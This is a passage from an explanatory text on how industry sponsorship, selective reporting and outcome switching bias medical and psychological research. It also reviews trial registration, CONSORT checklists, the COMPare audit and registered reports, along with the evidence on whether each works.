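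The tobacco industry even used the arguments of meta-research, claiming that reviews of passive smoking were unreliable because journals preferred significant results. Bero calls this invalid, since about 20% of the published peer-reviewed studies were non-significant. But those studies took about two years longer to appear, and they do not establish how many others went unpublished. Philip Morris also promoted standards of "good epidemiological practice" under which European officials would have disregarded any risk less than double the normal one. The largest European study of passive smoking had found an increase in lung cancer risk of about 16%, which officials would have had to disregard however strong the evidence for it became.

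### Drug trials

Tobacco companies were defending a product that kills its users. Drug companies might influence research less, because many of their products work and regulators examine their evidence. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, including Bero, reviewed 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by drug and medical device makers with studies that had other sponsors. Cochrane, an international organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, released their review as *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The 75 papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

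| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies relative to others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Adequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05–1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70–0.98 | 6 |

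If half of the other studies favoured the treatment, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones did. The effect is far smaller than in the tobacco reviews, but it influences thousands of trials that doctors rely on. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

Poor methods do not seem to explain the gap. The industry's studies were no worse than others at randomizing patients, concealing the next patient's treatment assignment, following patients up or reporting all outcomes, and they were better at blinding. Lundh's team concluded that the industry's bias comes from something standard quality checks do not measure.

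Part of the gap may arise because companies pay for large trials only after smaller ones have gone well, which would give them more favourable results without any distortion. But this cannot explain why the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched their own results less often, and it does not easily explain trials in which one company's drug competes with another's. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed head-to-head trials of the newer antipsychotic drugs and found that 90% of the company-sponsored ones favoured the sponsor's product. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid.

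### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

A trial with perfect randomization and blinding can still make an unfair comparison. If patients get too little of the rival drug, it will look ineffective, and if they get too much, it will cause more side effects. Quality checks mostly assess whether the researchers compared the groups properly rather than whether the comparison was worth making.

Companies can also choose which outcomes to emphasize or leave a failed trial unpublished, as happened with the antidepressants. They can have employees or contractors ghostwrite an article that academics then sign. This lets the company control the wording while readers credit the work to people who seem independent.

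Sponsors can also bias a literature without influencing any individual scientist. The 29 teams that analysed the same data on football referees all worked honestly, yet their estimates of racial bias differed widely. A sponsor that wanted to deny the bias could have funded only the teams whose methods gave the lowest estimates and let them publish whatever they found. It would have decided whose judgement counted, much as an AI developer does when it chooses the evaluators for approval training.

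### Study 329

Study 329 involved most of these methods. SmithKline Beecham, which became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) in 2000, paid for the trial to test its antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil in the United States) in adolescents. Psychiatric News' *Will Paroxetine Controversy Change Clinical Practice?* describes the design. For eight weeks, 275 patients aged 12 to 18 with major depression took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. The paroxetine dose was 20 to 40 mg a day, and doctors gradually raised the imipramine dose to 200 to 300 mg. According to imipramine's US label, adolescents generally do not need more than 100 mg, so the comparison was likely to make paroxetine look easier to tolerate.

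The protocol's two primary outcomes were the change in total Hamilton score and the share of patients who responded to treatment. Paroxetine did not significantly beat placebo on either. Martin Keller and 21 co-authors published the results in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. Their abstract emphasized four other measures on which paroxetine did better, and they concluded that the drug was "generally well tolerated and effective".

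According to the psychiatrist David Healy, the company's staff acknowledged in an internal document that neither Study 329 nor another trial, Study 377, had shown that paroxetine worked in minors. For commercial reasons, they proposed publishing the good parts of Study 329. The document became public at an FDA hearing in 2004.

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle civil and criminal charges, including that it unlawfully promoted paroxetine for adolescents and helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). A complaint filed in 2025 alleges that a ghostwriter produced the article, which its authors deny, and that at least 10 of the 22 authors made no substantial contribution.

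In 2015 a team that included Healy reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol and published the results in the *BMJ*. Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Neither drug significantly beat placebo on any outcome specified in the protocol. The team also found a clinically significant increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour on paroxetine, Gizmodo reported. The 2001 article had listed such events under "emotional lability".

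Healy and another member of the team, Jon Jureidini, disclosed that they had worked as experts for plaintiffs in cases against GSK, so they were not disinterested either. Calling the drug "ineffective" also goes slightly too far. Paroxetine's advantage over placebo was 1.6 points, close to the 1.8 that Kirsch's team found in adults, and a trial with about 90 patients per group could not rule out a benefit of that size. But the 2001 article was wrong to claim that the trial had demonstrated a benefit. Prescribing the drug for such a small benefit would also be hard to justify if it made some adolescents suicidal.

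The article is still in print. The journal attached an expression of concern in September 2025, after the article had been cited 451 times and George Murgatroyd had filed a lawsuit. Murgatroyd is a lawyer who had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking the drug. In March 2026 a judge dismissed his suit for lack of standing, and the journal had not yet finished its own review, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026). Demasi reports in *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329* that Murgatroyd has sued again and now wants the publisher to show buyers a corrective notice before they pay for the article.

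### Evidence in the companies' favour

Companies often disclose more about their trials than universities do. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that companies were more likely than universities and other non-government sponsors to report results to the US trial registry on time. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials and found the full protocol available for 359 (88%) and the statistical analysis plan for 336 (82%), but only five simply made their data available to others.

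The results still favoured the sponsor in 364 of these trials (89%). The share was 92% when companies paid for the whole trial and 80% when they shared the cost. Highly cited trials are a biased sample, since positive results attract more citations, but the association with funding appeared within that sample. Trials with a public protocol favoured the sponsor about as often as trials without one.

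The evidence on whether company funding is linked to spin is mixed. The cardiovascular and myeloma studies found no link. Chow and colleagues also found no association, but their sample is too small to rule one out. Spin appeared in 9 of their 14 industry-funded trials (64%) and in 17 of the 37 with government or other public funding (46%). *"Spin" in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013) found spin in the abstract conclusions of 8 of 9 company-funded trials, 6 of 10 non-profit trials and 1 of 4 with mixed funding. It did not test the difference, which was reasonable with so few trials.

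A weak link between company sponsorship and spin would not contradict the Cochrane review, because most studies of spin examine how authors report failed trials. A company that avoided failure by choosing a weak comparator, or never published the failed trial, would have left no report of failure for those studies to examine.

Sponsors may also want accurate answers at some stages of research. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger benefits in the studies without industry funding. This may be because a company that believes an inflated animal result could waste a lot of money on a human trial. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-sponsored studies (95%) drew conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the other 28 (75%).

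### Choosing the question

A sponsor can influence what researchers study as well as what they conclude. Three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. Scientists reviewed the proposals for some of its projects, and tobacco executives picked the others. *Industry-funded research and conflict of interest* (1996) found that the executives' projects were more likely to concern passive smoking, support the industry's position and provide arguments against regulation.

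But the peer-reviewed projects were useful to the companies too. These projects received $11.2 million between 1989 and 1993, compared with $4.0 million for the executives' projects, and 70% of them studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Even if those studies were accurate, they could have drawn scientists' and officials' attention away from tobacco smoke.

A study's design can also favor the answer its sponsor wants. The 16 Cities Study measured non-smokers' exposure to smoke at home and at work. *The Tobacco Industry’s Role in the 16 Cities Study* found that the study was meant to prevent restrictions on smoking at work, and that the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds never clearly disclosed how much it had contributed. The researchers combined workplaces that restricted smoking with those that did not, which made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home. Analyzed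 separately, the same data showed significant exposure at work and supported a workplace smoking ban.

Public funding only partly protects research from industry influence. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes how US officials worked with the sugar industry while planning a 1971 programme against tooth decay. The programme looked for ways to reduce the harm sugar does to teeth rather than ways to make people eat less of it. In the same period, the National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan research on a less hazardous cigarette because it thought they had expertise it lacked.

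Replication cannot correct a sponsor's influence over which questions get studied. A team that repeated every experiment on safer cigarettes might confirm all the results and still not learn what researchers could have discovered with the same money about helping people stop smoking.

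## Trial registration and reporting checklists

A trial registry is a public database in which researchers describe a trial, preferably before the first patient enrols. Supporters of registration wanted to make it harder for sponsors to bury or rewrite their results, though it does nothing about the questions sponsors prefer not to ask. The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, belongs to the US National Library of Medicine. It opened in 2000 and held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

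### What an entry records

A registry entry gives the trial's purpose, design, locations, recruitment status, rules for who can take part, and planned primary and secondary outcomes. The registry dates each version and keeps the old ones. An entry for trial A would have named blood pressure at twelve weeks as the primary outcome. If the group had later written an article mainly about sleep, readers could have seen the switch by checking the entry. The entry would have been less useful against the other temptations, such as dropping patients who missed doses or adjusting for age, because it need not describe the analysis in detail.

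A rule set by journal editors helped make trial registration common. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which included the editors of *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, announced that its members would publish a new trial only if its researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. The rule applied from July 2005, and between May and October of that year the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose from about 13,000 to almost 23,000.

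The second rule, the US law of 2007, addresses unpublished results. It covers most trials of drugs and medical devices with a connection to the United States, apart from the earliest safety studies. Sponsors must register these trials and post the results within about a year of collecting the last data on the primary outcome, whether or not a journal publishes them. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026) lists what they must post, including the number of patients at each stage, the results for every primary and secondary outcome, and the side effects. Detailed regulations took effect in January 2017. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that a court ruled in 2020 that the duty also covered trials from the decade before that.

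### Heart trials before and after 2000

The best-known evidence that registration changes results comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. The paper examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials were registered before publication, while none of the earlier ones were.

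Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to promote those measures, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the earlier rate.

Some other explanations for the drop in positive results fit badly. The share of trials that used a placebo was about the same in both periods (60% and 64%), so the later treatments were not tested against tougher alternatives. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Going by Kaplan and Irvin's own list, about half of the earlier trials measured a marker such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with only four of the later ones. But even among trials that counted events such as deaths and strokes, 7 of 14 earlier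 trials found a benefit and only 1 of 21 later trials did.

Kaplan and Irvin nonetheless did not claim that registration caused the decline. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The NHLBI had also become more involved in designing its trials. Because none of the early trials were registered and all of the later ones were, the data cannot separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000.

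Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials first received funding before 2000, when the registry opened, so most of them must have registered when they were already under way. Registering late could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes after seeing the final results, but it is a weaker commitment than registering before enrolling the first patient.

The NHLBI's trials may also be unusual. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, well above the NHLBI's 8%. A public funder may prefer questions whose answers are uncertain.

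The antidepressant trials allow a fairer comparison because the FDA judged about half of them positive in both the older and the newer group. Journals reported a much larger share of the newer negative trials as negative. *Reporting bias in clinical trials* cites a similar study of heart and diabetes drugs, in which 84% of the published trials from before the 2007 law were transparently reported, compared with 97% of those from after it. Registration probably made journals' reports more accurate, but it is unlikely to account for the whole fall from 57% to 8%.

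### Late, vague and missing entries

Registration can hold researchers to their original plan only if they register before the trial starts. *Towards monitoring of global health research* found that, of 200 trials, 74 (37%) were registered before they started and 76 (38%) were registered more than 60 days after. A team that registers late may already have seen some of its data, and can then list an outcome with a favorable result as if it had been planned.

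Many trials are never registered. The 2007 law does not cover most surgery, psychotherapy, exercise or diet trials, and a study cited in *Impact of searching clinical trials registers in systematic reviews* found that between 43% and 55% of published trials in such fields were unregistered. Journals' own rules don't always get trials registered either. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* (Won, Kim and colleagues, 2019) examined 322 acupuncture trials and found that 93 (54%) of the 171 published in journals whose instructions required registration were unregistered.

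Even among the 64 acupuncture trials that were registered on time and named a primary outcome in the article, 25 reported a different primary outcome from the one registered. In 15 of those 25, the change favoured a significant result.

A vague registry entry is harder to catch than a late one. In 2011 Deborah Zarin, who then directed ClinicalTrials.gov, and her colleagues distinguished four levels of detail in a registered outcome. The entry for a blood pressure trial could name only the subject (blood pressure), or it could add the measurement (systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings), the quantity taken from each patient (the change over twelve weeks), and how the group is summarized (the average change). If the entry said only "blood pressure", the researchers could later choose between the higher and lower reading, week eight and week twelve, and the average change and the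 share of patients who improved by a set amount. They could truthfully call any of the eight resulting outcomes the registered one.

Sponsors can also avoid having to post results by never declaring a trial finished. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier work that found researchers had deliberately left some completed trials marked as "ongoing".

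### Unreported results and the missing fines

In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due between March 2018 and September 2019, and called compliance with the 2007 law "poor, and not improving". According to a news report by Julie Steenhuysen, 41% had reported promptly and a third had not reported at all. An internal FDA analysis (2026) still found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that even for drugs the agency approved between 2016 and 2024, the average time to posting results exceeded the one-year limit.

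The law requiring some trials to report results still seems to do some good. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had posted results in the registry, compared with 77% in another study of trials that were legally required to do so. The two groups of trials differ in other ways, so the gap may overstate the law's effect.

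The maximum fine is now $14,724 per study per day (*Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*). By April 2026 the FDA had not collected any fines (TechTarget, *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*). The agency first sends a private warning, called a Pre-Notice, and may follow it with a public Notice of Noncompliance. It sent 232 warnings in 13 years (Fierce Biotech, *FDA urges clinical trial sponsors to report the results of their studies*). By July 2026 the FDA's list of public notices on *ClinicalTrials.gov* had eight names. Two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

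The few warnings the agency sent seem to have worked. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, obtained all the Pre-Notices sent up to April 2021. Of the 57 recipients with missing results, more than 90% had reported them by that August, taking a median of about three weeks. There was no comparison group, and some recipients might have reported anyway. But a sponsor that can produce overdue results in three weeks probably had them ready. The cancer drug company Acceleron had already published its results in a journal that charged for access, and added them to the registry only after the FDA threatened it with fines.

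In March 2026 the FDA tried a gentler approach on a much larger scale, sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Its earlier warnings named a specific trial and gave a 30-day deadline, so their success may not carry over to a mass mailing.

### COMPare: writing to the journals

The FDA polices missing results, but nobody does the same for switched outcomes in journal articles, so editors are left to enforce their own rule. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether they did. For six weeks in late 2015, the team checked every trial published in five leading journals against its protocol, or against its registry entry if no pre-trial protocol was public. Whenever an article departed from the plan without disclosing it, the team sent the journal a letter for publication.

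| Journal | Trials checked | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

The articles reported 55% of the planned secondary outcomes. They also added 365 unplanned outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that they were unplanned. The *BMJ* published the letters it received only as online comments, though it formally corrected one article. *The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish its letters.

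The *New England Journal* replied that any interested reader could compare an article with its protocol and registry entry. Goldacre's team took between one and seven hours per trial to make this comparison. *JAMA* regarded inaccurate registry entries as mainly a problem for the people who oversee registries. Both journals said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, but their articles included an average of three or four undeclared new outcomes.

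The editors of *Annals* argued that planned outcomes "can be suboptimal or wrong", so changing them may improve a trial. Goldacre's team agreed, and counted any change as correct reporting if the trial's authors had declared it. But authors had declared only 14% of the new outcomes.

COMPare's figure of 58 faulty trials out of 67 sounds worse than the evidence warrants, because any undeclared change meant a trial needed a letter, and most changes concerned secondary outcomes. The *New England Journal*, which rejected every letter, had reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes correctly. COMPare also did not measure whether the changes made treatments look better. An earlier systematic review that COMPare cites found a discrepancy in the primary outcome in a median of 31% of trials. In the studies that checked the direction, the switch favoured a significant result about half the time.

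### What a checklist asks for

Goldacre's team judged the articles against the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT), which all five journals were listed as endorsing. A group of trialists, statisticians and editors first published CONSORT in 1996. It consists of a checklist of items that every report of a randomized trial should contain and a diagram showing how many patients entered, left and finished the trial. Authors must describe, for example, how they calculated the sample size, how they generated the random sequence, and how they concealed the next assignment from the doctors enrolling patients. They must also define the planned outcomes and explain any changes to them.

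CONSORT covers how a trial is reported, so a badly run trial can satisfy it. If doctors could see which treatment the next patient was due to receive, they might steer sicker patients toward the drug or toward the placebo. An article that admitted this would meet CONSORT's item on allocation concealment, and its readers would know to distrust the result. In 1995 Kenneth Schulz and colleagues found that trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated treatment effects, measured as odds ratios, by about 40%.

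### Evidence by design

Most comparisons of articles from before and after a guideline show improvement, but they are the weakest evidence that the guideline works, because much else changes over the same years. In the heart trials Kaplan and Irvin reviewed, the share of articles with a patient flow diagram rose from 17% to 56%, and the share that clearly named a primary outcome rose from 77% to 100%.

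A 2012 study by Sally Hopewell and colleagues tracked abstracts in five leading journals month by month, before and after the publication of a CONSORT checklist for abstracts. In the two journals whose editors actively enforced the checklist, abstracts soon included about 1.5 more of the nine items. The other three journals showed no such change.

A 2012 Cochrane review by Lucy Turner and colleagues (not the Turner who studied antidepressants) pooled 50 cross-sectional evaluations comparing journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that do not, covering more than 16,000 trials. Endorsing journals did better on 25 of 27 measures of reporting, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was for allocation concealment, which 45% of trials in endorsing journals described adequately, compared with 22% elsewhere. These differences may exist because endorsing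 journals attract better trialists, and fewer than one in ten of the evaluations adjusted for such factors.

Won's team also compared registered and unregistered acupuncture trials. Registered trials were as likely as unregistered ones to report a significant primary outcome, and about as likely to contain spin when that outcome was not significant. In 2016, Agnès Dechartres and colleagues compared trials of the same treatments and found somewhat larger benefits in those that had not registered in advance, but the difference could have been due to chance.

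Randomized trials provide the strongest evidence on reminders to follow checklists, and their results have been discouraging. In 2016 Hopewell's team reported a trial in which some authors revising a manuscript received a checklist tailored to their type of trial. Their articles were no more complete than the others. In 2023 Benjamin Speich and colleagues reported two trials in which journals emailed some peer reviewers a short list of the most important items, again with no benefit. The journal *PLOS ONE* went further with reports of animal experiments and required a randomly chosen half of authors to submit a completed checklist. Kaitlyn Hair and colleagues found in 2019 that no article in either group fully complied.

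Trials in which someone checked the manuscript had better results. In 2020 David Blanco and colleagues had a specialist read some manuscripts at *BMJ Open* and tell the authors what was missing. The revised versions covered about 1.4 more of eight core items, though the trial included only 24 manuscripts. Help during writing may also work. Caroline Barnes and colleagues asked 41 master's and doctoral students in public health to write up parts of a trial, some of them with an online tool that explained each item as they reached it. They scored 7.1 out of 10 with the tool and 5.0 without.

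No one has randomly assigned trials to be registered or not, and doing so now would be unethical and impractical. Christopher Jones and colleagues came closest with a 2022 trial in which some peer reviewers received a summary of the registry entry for the manuscript they were reviewing. The summaries did not significantly improve the match between registered and published outcomes.

The weaker designs therefore give more favourable results, as they do for many medical treatments. The benefits that remain in the stronger designs come from a person who looks for a specific omission and asks for the missing information, as the FDA did with its Pre-Notices.

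### Complete reports and true results

The trials of checklists all measured whether reports were complete, and none measured whether their conclusions were more often correct. A complete report helps readers only if they use the information in it. In a 2013 survey by Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues, only about a third of peer reviewers had looked at the registry entry for the trial they were reviewing. Complete reporting also does little to prevent spin. Khan's team found spin in more than half of the abstracts from six leading cardiology and general journals, long after such journals had begun to require registration.

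Trial registration bears more directly than reporting checklists on whether findings are true, because it limits the choice of outcomes before the results can influence that choice. Authors can still choose among analyses, sponsors can still choose a weak comparator, and journals can still prefer positive findings. Only accepting papers before their results are known addresses the last of these problems.

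The latest revision of CONSORT, published in April 2025, is meant to close some of these gaps. The checklist has 30 items, up from 25 in 2010, including seven new ones and a new section on open science. Authors must now say where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, and whether they will share their data and code. The item on changes now covers analyses as well as outcomes, so an author who adjusted for age only after seeing the data should say so. An-Wen Chan, who found the switched outcomes in the Danish protocols, was one of the revision's lead authors. If the new items had applied in 2015 and editors had enforced them, Goldacre's team would have found public pre-trial protocols for more than 29 of their 67 trials.

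## Registered reports and pre-analysis plans

Registries and checklists don't oblige journals to publish null results. In 1999 a journal rejected the first paper by Chris Chambers, then a new doctoral student. Chambers recalls in *A vaccine against bias* that one reviewer thought the methods solid but the findings unimportant, and another called the results "only moderately interesting". In 2012 he was among several psychologists who proposed that journals should decide what to publish before anyone knows the results. Articles reviewed and accepted this way are called registered reports.

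### Two rounds of review

*The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the procedure. At Stage 1, researchers submit their question, theory, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan. Reviewers judge whether the question is worth asking and whether the study could answer it. If they are satisfied, the journal gives in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan and interpret the data fairly. The researchers then run the study, usually after depositing the plan in a repository.

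A Stage 1 reviewer of trial A could have pointed out that 196 patients gave it only a 32% chance of detecting a 3-point benefit. Some journals require 90% power, which would have taken about 900 patients. An ordinary reviewer sees the manuscript after the trial has ended and can only point out that the trial was too small.

At Stage 2 the authors add the results and discussion. Reviewers check that the authors followed their plan and that the evidence supports the conclusions. They may not reopen debate about the theory or methods, and the editor may not reject the article because of its results. A journal can still reject a badly run study, but only if the study fails a check that the authors named in advance and that does not depend on the main hypothesis. In trial A, that check might be a blood test showing that patients took the compound.

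Stage 1 removes the journal's chance to favour positive findings, and with it the authors' main reason to p-hack or HARK. At Stage 2, reviewers can compare the article with the approved plan and are asked to look for spin. Authors may run as many extra analyses as they like if they label them as exploratory.

Preregistration means publicly recording hypotheses, outcomes or analyses before seeing the data. It commits the researchers, but it doesn't commit any journal to publishing the study. A group that preregisters a trial and gets a p-value of 0.13 faces the same editors, and the same temptation not to publish, as a group that didn't preregister. Results-blind review is a different arrangement that hides the results of a finished study from reviewers but not from its authors.

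| Problem | Preregistration | Results-blind review | Registered report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal prefers positive results | Unchanged | Prevented at the first decision | Prevented |
| Authors p-hack or switch outcomes | Detectable if the plan is detailed and someone checks | Unchanged | Little to gain, and reviewers check |
| Authors never submit a null result | Leaves a public trace | Unchanged | Journal has already accepted the study |
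| Study is too small | Unchanged | Too late to fix | Reviewers can ask for more participants |

Researchers may still want a positive result from a registered report, because they have a theory to defend or hope to be cited. But an early analysis of 70 registered reports, in a preprint that Chambers and Tzavella cite, found that the reports received as many citations as comparable articles or slightly more.

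### How often the hypothesis succeeds

In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and 152 standard articles. The data supported that hypothesis in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% confirmation rate is hard to explain without selection. Even if every hypothesis psychologists tested were true, studies with the field's median power would confirm only 36% of them. Reaching 96% would then require 96% power.

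The 44% is harder to interpret because authors who know that a journal will publish their study whatever the result may test riskier ideas, and many use the format to repeat findings they doubt. Chambers and Tzavella report that only about half of the hypotheses in registered reports come from original studies. If the other half, the replications, succeeded 36% of the time, as in the 2015 psychology project, the original studies would have succeeded about 52% of the time. Replications of doubtful work therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

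Registered reports may also attract unusually careful authors, who would have reported their null results in any format. Chambers and Tzavella suggest comparing registered reports and ordinary articles by the same people, which would separate the format's effect from the authors' own habits.

Low power is a less obvious explanation because journals that offer the format tend to require large samples, but a sample planned from an inflated published effect will still be too small. A success rate of 44% would imply that about 46% of the hypotheses were true if the studies had 90% power, and about 87% if they had only 50% power. The success rate alone is therefore not enough to determine how many of psychologists' ideas are wrong. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, also concludes that the comparison is consistent with less selective reporting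 or fewer false positives but cannot distinguish between them.

Some of these explanations would also apply to ordinary preregistration, which makes it a useful comparison. *Preregistration in practice* matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies that had no preregistration. The preregistered studies did not have fewer positive results or smaller effects. An earlier comparison by Thomas Schäfer and Marcus Schwarz had found that preregistered studies had fewer positive results (64% against 79%) and smaller effects, but it counted registered reports as preregistered.

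One likely reason for the null finding is that the 193 studies had all won a badge or a prize for preregistering, which usually meant that a journal had published them. Preregistered studies that failed to support their hypotheses and went unpublished would usually have been left out of the sample. If so, a journal's promise to publish whatever the results does more to reduce bias than a preregistered plan does, though nobody has randomly assigned studies to one format or the other.

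### Ratings of quality

Editors might fear that promising publication in advance would fill their journals with dull or careless work. Courtney Soderberg, Timothy Errington and colleagues asked 353 researchers to review 29 registered reports and 57 comparison articles. About half of the comparison articles had the same lead authors as the registered reports, and the rest covered similar topics in the same journals.

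Each reviewer read one article of each kind, in random order. They rated the question and methods before reading the results, then rated the results, and finally the whole paper. Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) reports that registered reports did better, on average, on all 19 criteria. The advantage was substantial for the rigour of the methods and analysis and for overall quality, but for novelty it was small enough to be due to chance.

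Errington was director of research at the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that promotes registered reports. The blinding was also only partial, so some reviewers may have recognized the format and approved of it. But Chambers and Tzavella note that the results held among reviewers who were neutral or sceptical about registered reports. The researchers did not randomly assign studies to a format either, although they included other work by the same lead authors, which makes it less likely that the whole difference arose because more careful researchers chose registered reports.

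### Plans in economics

Preregistering an experiment often means less in economics than in psychology. The American Economic Association opened a registry in 2013, and its journals have required registration of field experiments since January 2018. Registration requires little information. Authors may attach a pre-analysis plan, which sets out the hypotheses, outcomes and statistical methods in detail, but about half do not, and the registry does not vet the plans.

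*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2022) separates the effect of a pre-analysis plan from that of registration alone. It uses 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles reporting randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. It counts a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended.

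The main tool was the caliper test, which compares how many results fall just above and just below the threshold for significance. Honest research should produce similar numbers on each side, so a surplus just above it suggests p-hacking or publication bias. Preregistered trials were no less likely than others to have results just above the threshold. Among preregistered trials, however, borderline results were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant when the trial had a pre-analysis plan.

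They also estimated how much likelier a significant result was to be published than a non-significant one.

| Articles | Number | Publication advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 times |
| Preregistered | 83 | 1.65 times |
| Preregistered without a plan | 39 | 2.09 times |
| Preregistered with a plan | 44 | 1.38 times |

A detailed plan therefore seems to help, but registration alone does not. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from 83 articles and the economists who wrote plans may have been more careful to begin with. The caliper test also cannot separate authors' p-hacking from journals' preferences, or detect results that authors pushed far past the threshold. In a revised version, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) add that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory, because authors who did not want to bind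 themselves could write vague ones.

The researchers wrote their own pre-analysis plan after collecting the test statistics but before recording which articles were preregistered. Because they could not prove that they had written it before running any analysis, they asked readers to treat the study as exploratory.

Many plans are already vague. George Ofosu and Daniel Posner examined 195 plans from economics and political science and concluded that they were not comprehensive enough to serve their purpose. The registry's rules were also not strictly enforced. Only 35% of the test statistics in the Association's journals came from preregistered trials, although some of those trials may have begun before the requirement.

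### Departures from the plan

A plan protects readers only if someone compares it with the published article. Aline Claesen and colleagues did this for all 27 studies that received a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between 2015 and 2017. Only two had followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its changes and nine disclosed none. The changes were mostly to sample sizes, rules for excluding participants, and statistical analyses.

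In 2023 Olmo van den Akker and colleagues compared 459 preregistrations in psychology with the articles that followed. About half of the studies left out a planned hypothesis, and more than half added one. The added hypotheses were not clearly more likely to be significant, so many of the changes may have been due to carelessness or made in response to reviewers. Annie Franco and colleagues examined a database of survey experiments that kept the full questionnaires on file. About 40% of the published studies did not report every experimental condition, and about 70% did not report every outcome.

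Departing from a plan can improve a study. If half the participants drop out, or a measuring device fails, the planned analysis may no longer answer the question. Lakens argues that researchers should then weigh the gain in validity against the greater risk of bias, and explain the change. The audits show that authors often leave out the explanation.

Registered reports make departures from the plan harder to hide, because the same journal handles the plan and the finished article. After in-principle acceptance, authors can make only minor changes, and only with the editor's approval (*Practical routes to preregistration*). Readers have not always been able to check for themselves, because in 2018 only half of 70 journals offering the format required authors to make the accepted plan public. By the time of Chambers and Tzavella's review, 87% of 213 journals required it. Comparing a plan with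 the finished article also takes hours, as Goldacre's team found with clinical trials, and *RegCheck* (2026) describes a software tool meant to make it easier.

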